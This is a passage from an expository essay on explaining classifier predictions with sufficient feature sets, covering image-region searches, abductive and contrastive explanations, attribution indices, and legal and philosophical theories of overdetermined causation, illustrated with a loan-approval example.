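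The percentages are probably the better guide. In a later review of their work, *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), the group wrote that about 30% of images have more than one explanation if two regions may share a patch. That fits the table of percentages, where 31% of images have between two and five such regions. The table of averages gives 4.51 per image. (The review puts the number of images at 5,000 instead of 50,000, so it isn't an exact check.)

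On that reading, about a fifth of the images have at least two non-overlapping regions that each suffice for this network. The true share could be higher, because a beam search can miss regions. The share also depends on how the experimenter removes the rest of the image. When the group blurred the other patches instead of blacking them out, they found small sufficient regions in more images. They suspect that black patches create false edges, which lower the network's confidence.

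### Arranging the regions in a graph

A list of sufficient regions doesn't show how the network's confidence changes when part of a region is missing. The group's structured attention graph does. Its top level contains up to three sufficient regions, chosen to overlap as little as possible. Each region branches into the smaller regions left after deleting a single patch, and each of these is shown with the network's confidence. The graph keeps branching in the same way but doesn't expand any region for which the confidence is below 40%.

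One graph explains why a VGG network labelled a photograph of a seashore "shopping cart". The network mistook a fence for the cart, and the fence's reflection added to the evidence. The network's confidence was over 83% with both and 52% with only the fence, while the reflection was not enough by itself. A list containing only the full region would not show this difference between the fence and its reflection.

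To test whether people understand a network better with these graphs, the group recruited 60 engineering students and gave each student one of three kinds of explanation. Each question showed two copies of a photograph with different parts covered, and the student chose the copy that the network would more confidently assign to the original class. Students with a graph averaged 8.6 correct answers out of 10. Those with heat maps averaged 5.4 (I-GOS) and 5.3 (Grad-CAM), barely better than the 5 expected from guessing.

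Another 40 students tried two reduced versions. One showed only the regions at the top, which is close to a plain list. The other showed the whole graph but did not highlight the parts relevant to a question. Students did significantly worse with either version than with the complete one. Much of the benefit therefore came from how the regions were presented, not just from having several of them.

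According to the review, students also needed 70% more time to read the graphs than to read heat maps. An earlier design didn't improve accuracy, although students spent 140% more time with it than with no explanation. Adding the highlighting raised accuracy from 66% to 86%.

These results probably overstate the advantage for ordinary use. The questions were about what happens when parts of an image are covered, which is exactly what a graph shows. The task also used images with multiple explanations, according to the review, whereas most images in the percentages table have only one separate region.

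The same kind of graph can show how the patches inside a sufficient region work together. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (2022) counts how many parts of each region still give fairly high confidence. The patches behave like an AND if few parts do, and more like a plain sum if many do.

### Lists with a guarantee

The photograph experiments test each region against one background, so a region that suffices on a black background may not suffice on grass. If a model can be written as a logical formula, as a decision tree can, a solver can check whether a set of features suffices whatever values the remaining features take.

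An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. The name comes from abduction, reasoning from an observation back to assumptions that would entail it. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) shows that the definition is a case of abduction in formal logic, with the prediction as the observation and the feature values as the assumptions.

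A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can change the prediction if their values change while the others stay fixed. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) says that a sufficient set explains why the model predicted this class, while a contrastive explanation explains why it didn't predict another.

If both features in the running example can take values from 0 to 1, the abductive explanations are {1} and {2}, and the only contrastive explanation is {1, 2}. For the AND, the two lists swap. The permitted values matter just as the choice of reference does. If x2 could be −1, the output could be min(1, 0) = 0 even with x1 fixed at 1, so the first feature would no longer suffice.

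Under the strict definition, the AND and the plain sum, (x1 + x2)/2, both have {1, 2} as their only abductive explanation at (1, 1), because lowering either feature changes the output. To handle numerical outputs, Huang and colleagues treat two outputs as the same if they differ by no more than a chosen amount. If that amount is 0.5, each feature of the plain sum is sufficient on its own, so the list again depends on a threshold.

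### Finding every set

*Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) describes how to compute one abductive explanation. We start with every feature fixed and release them one at a time. After each release, a solver looks for values of the released features that would change the class. If such values exist, we fix the latest feature again; otherwise it stays free.

In the running example, suppose we release the first feature. The second still guarantees an output of 1, so the first stays free. Releasing the second as well would allow (0, 0), so we fix it again and get {2}. If we start with the second feature, we get {1}. The result is guaranteed to suffice, but which feature it contains depends on the order of testing, as in a search for the smallest region. The guarantee covers only the class, so the paper proposes a version that also takes confidence into account.

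To find the rest, researchers use the fact that every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. If an abductive and a contrastive explanation had no features in common, we could fix all the features in the abductive one and still change the class by altering those in the contrastive one. That would contradict the guarantee that fixing the abductive features keeps the class the same. A set that shares a feature with every set in a list is called a hitting set for that list. The abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa.

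*Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* (Yu, Farr and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that predicts whether someone earns at least $50,000. For a separated man with a bachelor's degree who works at most 40 hours a week, it predicts that he earns less. The abductive explanations are {education, hours} and {education, marital status}. The contrastive explanations are {education} and {hours, marital status}. Changing only his education, to a doctorate, would alter the prediction. Once we fix education, hours and marital status can replace each other, like the two features of the running example.

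The relationship also gives a way to list every set and know when the list is complete. At each step, the algorithm finds a new minimal hitting set for the abductive explanations found so far and checks whether changing those features can alter the class. If it can, those features form a contrastive explanation. Otherwise, the remaining features are sufficient, and the algorithm reduces them to a new abductive explanation.

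For the running example this takes three steps:

- With nothing found yet, the hitting set is empty. Changing no features can't alter the output, so all the features together suffice. The algorithm reduces them to, say, {2}.
- The hitting set for {2} is {2}. Changing the second feature alone doesn't alter the output, so the other feature suffices, which gives {1}.
- The hitting set for {1} and {2} is {1, 2}. Changing both does alter the output, so {1, 2} is a contrastive explanation.

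No new hitting set remains, so the algorithm stops with both lists complete.

### Turning the list into scores

Someone who wants a number for each feature can calculate it from the list. Formal feature attribution scores each feature by the share of abductive explanations that contain it. In the income example, education gets 1, and hours and marital status get 1/2 each. A feature that scores 1 belongs to every abductive explanation, which makes it a contrastive explanation by itself and therefore necessary.

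Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2024), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, study three other scores, two of them taken from the theory of voting power:

- The Holler–Packel index counts the abductive explanations that contain the feature. Dividing it by the length of the list gives formal feature attribution.
- The Deegan–Packel index counts them too, but a set with two members adds only 1/2 to each member's score, a set with three adds 1/3, and so on.
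- The Responsibility index is 1 divided by the size of the smallest abductive explanation that contains the feature.

In their example, a bank approves a loan if the applicant is over 20 (A) and wants the money for education (B), or has a high credit score (C), or has a large bank balance (D). For an applicant who meets all four conditions, the abductive explanations are {A, B}, {C} and {D}. The table compares the scores. The Shapley value is computed against a reference in which all four conditions are false.

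| Score | Running example | AND | Loan: A, B, C, D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formal feature attribution | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 1) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |
| Holler–Packel index | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Deegan–Packel index | (1, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2, 1, 1) |
| Responsibility index | (1, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2, 1, 1) |
| Shapley value | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/12, 1/12, 5/12, 5/12) |

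The Shapley value of A is 1/12 because A changes the decision only when it comes after B and before C and D, which happens in 2 of the 24 orders. C changes the decision in 10 of them. Removing any one condition doesn't change the loan decision, and neither does adding A or B alone to the reference, so both tests would give A and B zero.

Formal feature attribution gives all four conditions 1/3, although the credit score is sufficient alone and age isn't. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026), which uses this method to summarise long lists, calls it an unbiased measure of influence. It is unbiased only in that it counts every set equally, whatever its size. The Deegan–Packel and Responsibility indices give more credit to features in smaller sets. But in the income example, the Responsibility index gives education, hours and marital status 1/2 each, which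 doesn't show that only education is necessary.

The scores all use the same list, but in the running example some give each feature full credit and others give each half. Biradar and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable. Suppose a feature's score can depend only on the abductive explanations that contain it, and a feature in none of them gets zero. If the model were f = x1, the only explanation would be {1}, so the first feature would have to get 1 for the scores to total 1. In the running example, {1} is still the only explanation that contains the first feature, so that feature must get 1 again, and by the same reasoning so must the second. The total is then 2, so no such score can always add up to 1. Formal feature attribution gives (1/2, 1/2) by letting the other feature's set affect the score, but its total still isn't always 1, as the AND shows.

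Biradar and colleagues also fault SHAP because it can credit a feature that appears in no abductive explanation. This happens in the running example if the input is (1, 0) and each feature is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The only abductive explanation is {1}, but the SHAP values are 3/8 and −1/8. The second value is negative because learning that x2 is 0, without knowing x1, makes an output of 1 less likely. That is a real effect on the average output, but it doesn't help explain what guarantees this prediction, so whether it is a fault depends on which of the two the user wants to understand.

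Their experiments test whether the scores can expose a model built to hide its bias, not how they treat redundant features. On realistic records of criminal defendants, the model used only race. On unrealistic inputs, such as those that LIME and SHAP generate, it used harmless features instead. For the version of the model designed to fool SHAP, SHAP ranked race first for 41.6% of defendants, while the three indices did so for 87% to 95%. But the Responsibility index often had ties, and it also ranked each of two harmless features first for about 60% of defendants.

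### How long the lists get

A complete list can be far too long to read. Yu and colleagues computed all the abductive explanations for 75 predictions by boosted trees, the same kind of model as the malware detectors. The inputs were headlines, tweets, and images reduced to 10 × 10 pixels. The average number of explanations per prediction ranged from 4,028 to 22,853 across five datasets. One prediction that distinguished a handwritten 1 from a 3 had 46,576 explanations.

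Redundancy can cause this growth. Suppose a model returns 1 only if at least one feature is present in each of ten pairs, and an input has all twenty features. Choosing one feature from each pair gives a minimal sufficient set, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 of them. There are only ten contrastive explanations, one for each pair. The contrastive list is better to show a reader here because it includes each pair of substitutes once. If the model instead needs both features from at least one pair, the counts reverse, and there are ten minimal sufficient sets and 1,024 contrastive explanations.

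Yu and colleagues prove that computing formal feature attribution from a short list of contrastive explanations is as hard as a standard counting problem with no known efficient method, even if every contrastive explanation has only two members. In their tests, listing all the abductive explanations directly took 54 minutes per prediction on average and about eight hours in the slowest case. Searching mainly for contrastive explanations took over five hours on average to finish, but it found a varied sample of abductive ones early. Yu and colleagues therefore start with the contrastive search and switch to the direct one, after 107 seconds on average. The combined method took 58 minutes to finish, and a user can stop it at any time and take an estimate.

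Huang and colleagues avoid some of this work by building their scores from contrastive explanations, which lets them compute the scores for decision trees in polynomial time. On single trees, their method took less than 0.01 seconds per prediction. For boosted trees on a vehicle dataset, it averaged 493 seconds, compared with 433 for the score based on abductive explanations and 0.001 for SHAP. The lists of contrastive and abductive explanations contain equivalent information, but on one dataset the scores calculated from them often ranked different features at the top.

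Finding even one sufficient set can be hard if it has to be the smallest. In the loan example, {A, B} is minimal, but {C} is smaller. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) summarises earlier proofs that, for a decision tree, finding a minimal set is feasible but finding the smallest is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Finding the smallest set is harder still for neural networks.

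Strict guarantees also tend to produce large sets, because a single unlikely combination of the other features can rule a set out. Researchers therefore sometimes require the prediction to hold only with a certain probability, such as 95%. This makes sets smaller but harder to find. Adding a feature can then make a sufficient set insufficient, which can't happen with a strict guarantee, so removing features one at a time may miss a smaller set. Bassan and colleagues prove that if we instead ask which features suffice on average over a fixed dataset, we can find a minimal set in polynomial time for any model, including a neural network. But that set describes the model's general behaviour and may leave out a feature that was sufficient for a particular prediction.

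For photographs, researchers have mostly given up the guarantee over every possible background. Kelly and Chockler argue that the assumptions that make logic-based explanations computable don't hold for image classifiers. Their definitions have the same formal properties as logic-based explanations, but their algorithm only has to run the classifier on masked images. It finds sufficient, necessary and complete regions in about 6 seconds per image on ResNet-50. The widest beam search in *One Explanation is Not Enough* took 28 seconds to find its regions, although on a different network. MULTEX, which Chockler and colleagues used to find the three regions for "racket", also works without access to the model's internals. They report that it found more explanations than existing tools in tests on three models and three datasets.

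*Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) replaces the square patches with superpixels, groups of neighbouring pixels that look alike, and collects as many sufficient sets as a beam search can find in each image. It then uses these sets to describe how a classifier behaves across many images. Collecting several sets from each image makes the description less likely to omit a useful part because the search happened to keep a different one.

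## Should both features be credited?

Listing the sufficient sets only postpones the choice among the four answers, because anyone who turns the list into scores still has to decide whether each feature in the running example gets 1, 1/2 or 0. Lawyers and philosophers have long argued over the same kind of case, usually using fires as the example. They call an event overdetermined if two or more causes were present and each would have been enough to produce it.

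### The argument from symmetry

Khakzar and colleagues argue that their two patches contribute equally to the output, so an explanation should credit them equally. The symmetry axiom is a more general form of this argument. Swapping the two features of the running example leaves its table of outputs unchanged, so any reason to prefer one of them must come from outside the table, for example from the starting values of a mask.

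Treating the features equally rules out (1, 0) and (0, 1), but it allows (0, 0) and (1, 1) as well as (1/2, 1/2). Singling out (1/2, 1/2) also requires completeness, which here means that the attributions add up to 1. Completeness needs a separate justification. It is unavoidable when dividing a fixed sum of money, but there is no obvious reason to impose it when we want to know what the model responded to.

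### Naming only one

The case for crediting only one feature is that explanations should be short. Once we know that the left dog is enough for the label "dog", mentioning the right dog adds nothing to our understanding of why the network returned that label.

An example in Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* supports crediting both features. Two arsonists drop lit matches in different parts of a dry forest, and either match alone would burn down the whole forest. By Halpern and Pearl's definition of a cause, each match is a cause of the fire. But the second part of *Causes and Explanations* defines an explanation separately, as roughly what a person needs to know to account for the event. One match is enough for that, so each arsonist alone is an explanation of the fire. We can therefore hold that both matches caused the fire and that naming one of them explains it.

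*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* objects that a small sufficient set may leave important features outside it. It proposes choosing the set with the lowest value of

α × (distance between the output with only the set and the full output) + (1 − α) × (distance between the output without the set and the reference output),

where α is between 0 and 1. In the running example, keeping one feature preserves the output, so the first distance is 0. Removing that feature also leaves the output at 1, so the second distance is 1 and the total is 1 − α. For both features together, both distances are 0. The pair therefore wins for any α below 1, unless a limit on size allows only one feature, in which case the tie returns.

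Someone who prefers short explanations can reply that they never asked for a necessary set. The disagreement is then about how people read an unmarked feature. If a heat map marks only the left dog, many readers will conclude that the network ignored the right one. A caption such as "this region is enough on its own" would avoid the problem.

### Why the but-for test fails

The case for crediting neither feature is that removing either one alone would not change the output. Lawyers use this reasoning in the but-for test, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened but for the act. Halpern and Pearl trace the idea to the philosopher David Hume, who wrote of a cause and its effect that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed".

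Suppose two people carelessly start fires that meet and burn down a house, and either fire alone would have burned it down. Under the but-for test, a fire caused the loss only if the house would have survived without it. Neither fire meets this condition, so each person could escape liability by pointing to the other's fire. American courts have held both people liable in such cases.

In 1985, the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a test that gives the same answer as the courts. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* explains that Wright, building on earlier work by Hart and Honoré and by Mackie, defined a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). A feature passes the test if some sufficient set would stop being sufficient without it. In the running example, each of the two features is sufficient alone and the empty set isn't, so both pass. A null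 feature never passes, because any set that suffices with it also suffices without it.

Wright and Puppe (2024) still defend the test in *Causation* and call the but-for criterion inadequate. Fumerton and Kress (2001) wrote in *Causation and the Law* that most scholars considered Wright's analysis an improvement on Hart and Honoré's, and that no critic had undermined its central idea.

Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, worries that courts have moved too far from the but-for test. He warns that reasoning about sets of causes may lead them to find causation where a person's conduct was neither a but-for cause nor sufficient. This can happen in the model that needs any two of three features. When all three are present, none is necessary or sufficient by itself, but each passes the NESS test because it is necessary to a sufficient pair. The worry doesn't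 apply to the running example, where each feature is sufficient. In the three-feature model, crediting only features that are necessary or sufficient by themselves would mean crediting none for an output that rose from 0 to 1, which seems worse if we want to know what the model used.

The legal argument doesn't fully apply to features. The law holds both people liable partly because otherwise nobody would pay for the house. A feature such as a dog in a photograph can't be liable for anything, so that reason supports crediting both features only where credit has consequences for someone, as it does for publishers whose income depends on attribution.

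The law also separates who caused the fire from how to split the damages, two questions that an attribution score combines. Both people can be liable for the whole loss, but the owner collects the value of the house only once. The first question corresponds to (1, 1), and the second to (1/2, 1/2).

### Actual causes

Halpern and Pearl keep the idea that an effect depends on its cause, but allow us to test the dependence under a changed circumstance, which they call a contingency. Their definition has three parts:

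- The candidate cause and the effect both happened.
- There is some contingency under which changing the candidate would change the effect. Under the same contingency, leaving the candidate alone must leave the effect in place, even if we restore events between the cause and the effect to what actually happened.
- The candidate contains nothing superfluous.

In the contingency where the second match was never lit, the forest burns if the first arsonist's match is lit and survives if it isn't, so the first match is a cause. The same reasoning applies to the second match. The third part of the definition rules out "dropped a match and sneezed" as a cause.

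Each match is also a cause if the forest burns only when both are lit, so this definition doesn't distinguish the running example from the AND. Halpern and Pearl discuss an alternative in which the cause of the first fire is that at least one of the matches was lit. They say they have no strong intuition about how best to handle such either-or causes.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) separates cases where either match suffices from cases where both are needed. Its definition lets us hold other events fixed only at their actual values, so we can no longer suppose the second match was absent when testing the first. If either match suffices, the only cause is the two matches together, and each match is part of a cause. *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) applies the same definition to lightning and a dropped match. Each is a cause by itself if the wood is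 wet and needs both to burn, but only the pair is a cause if either suffices.

The modified definition gives some support to the view that neither feature deserves credit by itself, though a method that follows it could still give the pair one joint credit. But the 2015 paper also says that parts of causes play a role similar to the one causes play in the earlier definitions, so some of the disagreement is only about whether to call each feature a cause or part of a cause.

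### When one cause gets there first

Halpern and Pearl begin with a different version of the two fires, taken from Wright, in which fire A burns down the house before fire B reaches it. They consider fire A the cause even though the house would have burned anyway, and say that many juries would agree.

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern show how to represent this with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Both throws are accurate, but Suzy's rock arrives first. If we record only who threw and whether the bottle broke, we get the table of the running example, and both throws are causes. If we also record whose rock hit, only Suzy's throw is a cause. To test Billy's throw, we imagine that Suzy didn't throw. Under the definition, his throw is a cause only if the bottle still breaks when we keep the fact that his rock never hit it. The bottle doesn't break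 in that case, because neither rock hits it.

One feature can preempt another in a computer program in the same way. Suppose a decision tree checks the first feature, returns 1 if it is present, and checks the second only if the first is absent. The tree's outputs match the running example's table, but at (1, 1) it never checks the second feature, so the second feature is in Billy's position and only the first is a cause.

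This limits the argument from symmetry. Swapping the features changes the steps the tree takes but not its outputs. Someone who wants to explain the function should treat the features equally, while someone who wants to explain what the program did has a good reason to choose (1, 0). The objection that DeepLIFT can give different credits for two networks computing the same function depends on the assumption that the aim is to explain the function.

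### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern turn Halpern and Pearl's yes-or-no definition into a number. If an event is a cause, its degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other things we have to change before the effect depends on that event. If the event isn't a cause, its degree is 0. In the running example, we have to remove one feature before the output depends on the other, so k = 1 and each feature gets 1/2. In the AND, the output already depends on each feature, so k = 0 and each gets 1.

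When two features each suffice, each one's degree of responsibility is 1/2, the same as its Shapley value, but degrees of responsibility aren't shares of a total. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, a candidate wins an election 11–0. Five other voters would have to switch before any one vote could change the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6, and the eleven degrees add up to 11/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters has a degree of 1, for a total of 6. The Shapley value, with a vote for the opponent as the reference, gives each supporter 1/11 in the first election and 1/6 in the second. Shapley values always add up to 1 in these elections, but degrees of responsibility need not, because each measures how close one vote came to deciding the result.

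Chockler and Halpern therefore suggest using the degree of responsibility to measure fault tolerance. If a component of a system has a degree of 1/3, two others have to fail before the outcome depends on it. The Responsibility index has a similar name but orders the two cases the opposite way, giving more credit in the running example than in the AND.

The table compares the tests when all the features are present.

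| Test | Running example | AND | Any two of three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| But-for | Neither | Both | None |
| NESS | Both | Both | All three |
| Halpern and Pearl's definition | Each | Each | Each |
| Modified definition | Only the pair | Each | Every pair |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 each | 1 each | 1/2 each |

All these tests require us to know how the model works. When agents are uncertain, Chockler and Halpern define their degree of blame as their average degree of responsibility over the situations they consider possible before acting. If ten marksmen fire and each thinks he is as likely as the others to have the only live bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10, although only one is responsible for the death.

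An analyst can take a similar average using their own beliefs about the model. Suppose two columns are always equal and the analyst thinks the model is equally likely to compute their OR or to use only the first column. The first column's average credit is then (1/2 + 1)/2 = 3/4, and the second's is (1/2 + 0)/2 = 1/4.

### Full credit minus the overlap

The case for giving both features full credit, (1, 1), is that each would have produced the output alone. One objection is that the credits total 2 when the output rose by only 1. We can answer it by reporting the overlap separately.

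*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) proposes doing this by splitting each feature's Shapley value into a main effect and its share of the interactions with other features. With two features, the interaction is a feature's removal credit minus its addition credit, which is 0 − 1 = −1 for the running example. Each feature's share is half of this, so its main effect is 1/2 − (−1/2) = 1. The explanation then consists of two main effects of 1 and an interaction of −1, which add up to 1.

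For the AND, the main effects are (0, 0) and the interaction is +1. For the plain sum, the main effects are (1/2, 1/2) and the interaction is 0. The three functions have the same Shapley values but different decompositions, so this format satisfies completeness and still shows the redundancy. Its disadvantage is length, because n features have n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 1,225 for 50 features.

### What people judge

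Lundberg and Lee compared attribution methods with the judgments of people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They assumed that a good explanation of a model should agree with one given by a person who understands the model.

In one task, 52 people read about three men who earned money as a group, based on the highest number of questions any one of them answered correctly. The men got 5, 4 and 0 right, so the group earned $5, and participants assigned credit for it. The first two men are like the unequal pair but with larger amounts, since they would earn $5 and $4 separately and $5 together. The Shapley value gives the three men $3, $2 and nothing.

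Lundberg and Lee report that participants' answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. They show only the most common answer, so it isn't clear how many of the 52 people gave it. One of the paper's reviewers described the agreement with SHAP as perfect. If it was, the most common answer gave the second man $2 even though the others would have earned $5 without him. That would count against both the but-for test and the view that one feature is enough. But participants were dividing a fixed sum, so they could hardly give both men full credit.

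The other task, with 30 people, used a sickness score that was 5 with only a fever or only a cough, 2 with both and 0 with neither. For a patient with both, each symptom's Shapley value is (5 − 3)/2 = 1. Equal credit is again a natural answer, but adding the second symptom lowers the score, whereas adding a second feature in the running example has no effect.

The same reviewer, in comments published by NIPS (2017), objected that the cases favoured SHAP. The reviewer gave the example of a unit in an image network whose output is positive only when the input closely matches some pattern. The unit returns 0 for white noise, so a person might give every pixel zero credit, while SHAP might give positive credit to pixels that resemble the pattern and negative credit to the rest. The reviewer later wrote that the revisions had addressed the concerns, but the published paper reports only the two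 tasks above.

In the later study of tree models, Lundberg and colleagues showed 34 people a decision tree for the risk of a disease. The average risk was 20, and a patient with both fever and cough had a risk of 80. Participants divided the 60-point increase between the two symptoms and could enter any numbers. The most common answer was equal credit. A smaller group gave more to fever, which came first in the tree, and fewer still gave more to cough.

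The tree computes an AND, so each symptom is necessary. Someone who reasons by the but-for test would credit the symptoms equally in the tree and credit neither feature in the running example. The result therefore doesn't show what people think about causes that each suffice. In a more direct experiment, participants would read two versions of the same story, one where either cause is enough and one where the effect needs both, and assign credit without a fixed total. If they gave each cause less credit when either was enough, their judgments would resemble the degree of responsibility. If they gave the same amounts in both versions, symmetry alone might explain their judgments.

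People's judgments may also depend on facts that are not in any table of outputs. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, says that normality and typicality are well known to affect which events people call causes. People might blame an arsonist more than a lightning bolt even if either would have burned the forest. An explanation that agrees with intuition can be easier to understand, but this agreement is weak evidence that it describes the model correctly.

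### One loan, four questions

Most of the disagreement disappears once we know what the explanation is for. Suppose a bank's model approves a loan if the applicant has a clean payment record and either a high income or large savings. The model also receives the name of the local branch but ignores it. Our applicant has all three advantages, and the reference applicant has none.

| Rule | Income | Savings | Payment record | Branch |
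| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest sufficient set | 1 (or 0) | 0 (or 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Removing one at a time | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| NESS | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 0 |

First, the bank may want to know which features are enough to keep the approval, so that it can ask for as few documents as possible. A smallest sufficient set identifies those features. The applicant has to prove her payment record and either her income or her savings. It doesn't matter which of the two the search picks, although a list of all such sets would let her send whichever document is easier to find.

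The applicant may instead ask what would have to change for her to lose the loan. If she is about to leave her job, a score of zero for income is correct, because her savings are enough for approval. But if she also plans to spend her savings, scores of zero for both income and savings would mislead her. She needs to know that the model would reject her if her payment record worsened, or if she lost both her income and her savings.

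A rejected applicant with a clean record, a low income and small savings could get approved by raising either their income or their savings. Because either would be enough for approval, low income and small savings are both necessary for the rejection. Changing one feature at a time therefore identifies both features, although it identifies neither when an applicant already has a high income and large savings.

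An auditor may want to know every feature the model responds to, for instance because a rule forbids the use of savings data. The NESS row is the right one for this. A smallest sufficient set might leave savings out, and the removal test gives them zero credit. The Shapley value for savings is above zero here, but it would shrink if the model accepted more substitutes for them, and an auditor who looked only at the largest credits could miss savings. However, checking one approved applicant can't fully establish that the model ignores a feature. If neither she nor the reference applicant has a guarantor, a guarantor gets zero credit even if the model uses one for other people.

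Finally, the bank may buy the income, savings and payment data from three companies and want to divide $60 among them for each approved loan. The amounts must then add up to $60, and the Shapley value gives $10 each to the income and savings companies and $40 to the payment company. Using degrees of responsibility as fractions of $60 would cost $120, and full credit for every feature that passes the NESS test would cost $180. The bank might prefer another division, since the Shapley value can reward a company for supplying copies of its data. If the bank only wants to know whether it could cancel one contract, the removal test is more useful. It could cancel either the income or the savings contract without affecting this loan, but not both.
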